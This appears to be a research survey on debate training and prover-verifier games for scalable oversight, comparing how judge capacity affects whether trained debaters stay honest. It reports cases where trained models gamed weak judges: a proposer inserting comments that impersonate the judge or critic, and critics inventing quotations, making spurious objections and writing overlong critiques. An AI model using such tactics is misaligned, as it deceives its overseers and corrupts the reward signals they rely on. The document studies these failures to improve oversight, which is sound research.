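The case for separation may be stronger for more capable models. Jiao and colleagues cite evidence that part of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from the places where a model's writing differs most from the original model's. If unusual reasoning helps a model perform well, forcing it to write readably could eventually make it worse. Their 4-billion-parameter model showed no such loss, but the problem may appear only in larger models or on harder tasks.

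The translator would then have to follow the solver's reasoning, which might be difficult. This was easy in Kim and Lee's experiment because the solver and translator were versions of the same model. But of the 12 models Roytburg and colleagues compared, GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked second to last for how much its reasoning helped weaker models. A translator for a solver like that might need to be almost as capable as the solver, in which case it would be no easier to trust.

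A translator could also replace the solver's argument with an entirely different one, because Kim and Lee's definition of faithfulness requires only that the final answers match. This is fine for checking the answer, but a person who wants to know why the solver gave it would still have to read the solver's own reasoning, which training for correctness alone may have made hard to follow.

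## Does the judge's capacity matter in the same way in debate training?

A stronger judge seems to make debate training more robust. Nobody has shown that debate training fails when the judge is too strong, though prover-verifier training did fail with Kirchner and colleagues' largest verifier. Most debate studies vary the judge without training the debaters, so they can't show how the judge's capacity affects training. The few that train debaters suggest that an opponent can partly make up for a weak judge, as long as the opponent doesn't learn to fool the judge too.

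### What an opponent changes

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models by self-play, in which copies of a model compete with each other. Two debaters take turns making short statements, and a human judges which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

In many later versions of debate training, a proposer writes a solution and a critic argues against it. If six of eight judge votes go to the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gains by pointing out a mistake that the judge would have missed. The verifier in a prover-verifier game gets no such help with the solution it is checking.

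Debate researchers usually keep the judge fixed while the debaters train, so the debaters can keep exploiting any weakness they find. The test of stability is then how long the debaters can train before the judge's accuracy falls. The proposer may get the judge to accept a wrong solution, and the critic may get it to reject a right one.

### Debate with a verifier that also trains

Hammond and Adam-Day's experiment on checking computer programs is an exception, because the verifier trains too. They collected 4,877 programming problems with two human-written solutions each, and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of the two. The median bug changed seven characters. A GPT-4o-mini verifier then judged whether a program was correct, with help from one or two GPT-4o provers. Both models trained on their own successful transcripts for eight rounds of expert iteration.

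In the two protocols that worked best, the verifier questions either a single prover or two provers that share a goal but can't talk to each other. Both were about 11 points more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Debate improved accuracy less because the verifier came to reject too many correct programs.

Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that debate favours rejection in this task because a prover arguing against a program needs to find only one bug, while its opponent must defend every line. The verifier was also reluctant from the start to accept code, even after a lot of work on its prompt.

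Expert iteration made this worse. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of programs, whether or not they are correct. Half of the programs are correct, so it correctly accepts 10% of all programs and correctly rejects 40%. The verifier trains only on transcripts where it was right, so 80% of its training examples end in rejection, although half of the programs should be accepted. Finetuning on this data can't correct the bias and can strengthen it.

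"Stabilised" expert iteration adds the missing acceptances. In the first round, the researchers keep 80% of the verifier's transcripts regardless of the verdict, and replace each verdict with the true label. They filter the other 20% as before. In the example above, the share of training examples that end in acceptance rises from 20% to about 47%. The share of replaced verdicts falls steadily to zero over training.

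This greatly reduced the excess rejections. It changed the average accuracy of the interactive protocols only slightly, raising some and lowering others, but it helped all of them on their worst cases. The researchers ran each test problem ten times, and the share of problems the verifier got wrong on all ten runs fell for every protocol. Debate did particularly well on this measure.

The verifier trained alone also became much more accurate with true labels. Some of the original 11-point advantage may therefore have come from ordinary expert iteration training the baseline poorly, rather than from the provers' help.

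The experiment shows that a verifier can look too weak for debate when the real problem is its training data. It used one pair of models, so it doesn't show how much capacity a verifier needs. The same researchers varied the verifier's depth in their graph experiment, and depth made no difference under debate.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the first significant gain from training debaters. An attempt at Anthropic in 2023 had failed to produce one. The debaters, based on Llama 3 8B, argued about short stories that the judge could read only through the debaters' quotations. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers finetuned on judgements of earlier debates and then kept fixed.

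The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the initial ones. In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Training models for consultancy made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

Over training, debaters came to quote almost twice as much of the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Debaters' performance with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their performance with an untrained GPT-4o judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit one particular judge.

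This is encouraging for debate but is little evidence about weak judges. GPT-4 Turbo is generally much more capable than Llama 3 8B, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. The judge was also just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side can reply, so it may have benefited from hearing both sides more than from any refutation.

The most informative training study is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). It trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The debaters' reward never used the true answer, unlike the main reward in Kirchner and colleagues' game.

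They tracked the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect judgements and 0 for judgements unrelated to the truth. For example, if half of the solutions are correct and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, its MCC is 0.52. If the proposer then learns to get 80% of its wrong solutions accepted, the MCC falls to 0.14 while the proposer's average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.85.

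In training without a critic, reward rose while the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy fell. The proposer learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time.

With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and reached 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. The steadiness is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

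Some of the delay before the judge's accuracy fell could come from slower training, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to solve problems. But the proposer and critic had both roughly stopped improving by 40% of the way through, and accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, so slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

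### Can more debate make up for a weaker judge?

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Debaters fooled this judge sooner, as we would expect if capacity matters.

Giving the proposer a second turn, to reply to the critic, helped a lot with the weakened judge. That judge's accuracy held up best with both a critique and a reply, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. With the reply, the proposer became almost as accurate as it did with the standard judge and no reply. In preliminary runs, the extra turn didn't help the standard judge, probably because its accuracy was already holding up.

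This comparison is less vulnerable to the problem with learning rates, since both kinds of debate train two roles. The weakened judge with a reply was less accurate throughout than the standard judge without one, but its accuracy fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more than the judge's initial accuracy. If so, judges could be chosen by how slowly their accuracy falls.

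Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a similar benefit from extra turns without updating any weights. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions and critiques, then selected those that a weaker judge scored as most favourable to their author. Selecting from more attempts imitates the pressure of training. On coding problems with Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, stronger selection made the proposer win more often but solve fewer problems correctly. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. But on formal mathematics proofs, the reply lowered accuracy.

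The two studies disagree about whether the critic needs to improve along with the proposer. Arcadia Alignment found no significant benefit from selecting stronger critiques, while Kenton and colleagues found that training against a fixed critic worked no better than having no critic. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. Choosing the best of 20 solutions may not be enough to find a fixed critic's blind spots, whereas a long training run offers many chances to find them. Arcadia Alignment also tested only 28 questions in its main experiments, which would make a small benefit hard to detect.

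### When the critic fools the judge

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but gave the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

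With the weakened judge, even short critiques became dishonest. The critic invented quotations, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and used capital letters for emphasis. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar project by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate easier mathematics problems before a weaker judge. That critic learned to win with spurious objections, but the proposer became more accurate.

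The proposer can keep improving while the judge gets worse, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a critic's bluffs lower those rates to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still three times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward. The proposer can still learn from these rewards, though more slowly.

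Training a critic to help the judge is harder. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when they rewarded it directly for doing so. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear reward, or the critic may have been able to change them too rarely. Either problem would limit how much a better critic can help.

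More elaborate rules don't automatically solve the problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train models in prover-estimator debate. They report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions.

### Should the judge train too?

No debate study has directly compared a fixed judge with one retrained on the debaters' latest tactics. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than repeatedly updating a reward model, because the critic improves along with the model it checks. But their critic also learned to exploit the judge, and retraining the judge might have corrected some of its weaknesses, such as its preference for long arguments.

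Training a judge beforehand can help. Arnesen and colleagues finetuned their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, partly because it initially agreed with consultants 72% of the time, though only half of them were arguing for the right answer. Finetuning made the judge more accurate and its confidence better calibrated.

Evidence from outside debate is similar. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used Qwen3-4B to reward another model's responses. With the original Qwen3-4B as judge, rewards rose quickly, but the responses showed only limited improvement when graded by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. A Qwen3-4B judge finetuned to imitate gpt-oss-120b gave much better results, so size alone didn't determine whether the judge was useful. But models trained against judges finetuned this way learned to write adversarial responses that scored well on a popular benchmark,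 so training the judge once didn't make it secure.

### Judge strength without training

Studies that use existing models as debaters can test whether a judge benefits from reading a debate, but not whether that judge would remain accurate when the debaters are trained to win.

The early results depended a good deal on what the judge could read. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who couldn't read the passage being debated, and helped more when the debaters were more capable. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found much the same for reading comprehension but couldn't reproduce it on other tasks. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Hammond and Adam-Day note that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspected a lack of debate training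 was one reason.

More capable judges often make better use of a debate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Engels found that success depended on the judge's general ability and hardly at all on the debaters'. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the weakest judge did 6.3% better with the cooperative format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may find it too hard to choose between two sophisticated arguments.

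But general ability doesn't always predict which judges will benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, on scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% and GPT-5.2's from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this could be due to chance.

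People started with much lower accuracy than these two models, so they had more room to improve. Their accuracy was lower partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Still, the result is a warning against using a small model as a stand-in for a human judge.

### Is there a workable middle range?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to identifying a middle range of judge capacity, though it tested several pairs of models without training them. It concludes that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A judge could therefore be too weak to use a critique or too strong to need one.

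*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), by the same researchers, added mathematics problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions and is 1 for a perfect judge. In the "solution alone" column, the judge reads the proposer's solution without further argument.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution alone | Full debate |
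|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.833 |
| Same | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.791 |
| Same | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.739 |
| Same | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.575 |

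Debate clearly helped in the first four rows. Elasky and colleagues count gpt-oss on mathematics as a fifth success because they compare debate with a consultancy in which the proposer then defends its solution. That defence made the judge perform worse, so debate's advantage there came mostly from avoiding this harm.

The gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge doesn't explain which pairs benefited from debate. On code, the larger Qwen debater solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, and debate helped. Debate didn't help the gpt-oss pair, which had almost the same gap (8.7 points), or the smaller Qwen pair, which had a gap of 13.2 points. A developer would learn more by testing how well the critic and judge recognise wrong solutions than by comparing their sizes.

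However, the evidence for two separate limits is weak. In each of the original five pairings, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so none tested what happens when only one fails. The supposed upper limit also differs from the one in the prover-verifier game. A judge as good as the critic gains nothing from the debate, but that doesn't mean training with such a judge would become unstable or make solutions harder to read.

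Even the successful pairings might stop working during training. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right about a program, but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The judge seems to have relied heavily on the critic. That works well when the critic is free to agree with the proposer, as in these experiments, but a critic rewarded for winning could exploit it.

Kenton and colleagues' training runs give some reason to doubt that debate has the same upper limit on the judge's capacity. Their standard judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the proposer could at the start, yet training was more stable with it than with the weakened judge. But they measured accuracy and not whether people could follow the solutions, and the largest verifier in the 2024 game did badly on the second measure.

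No study seems to have trained debaters against more than two strengths of judge. A proper test would train the same debaters against several judges from one model family, keep the learning rate and word limit the same, and have people check the solutions.
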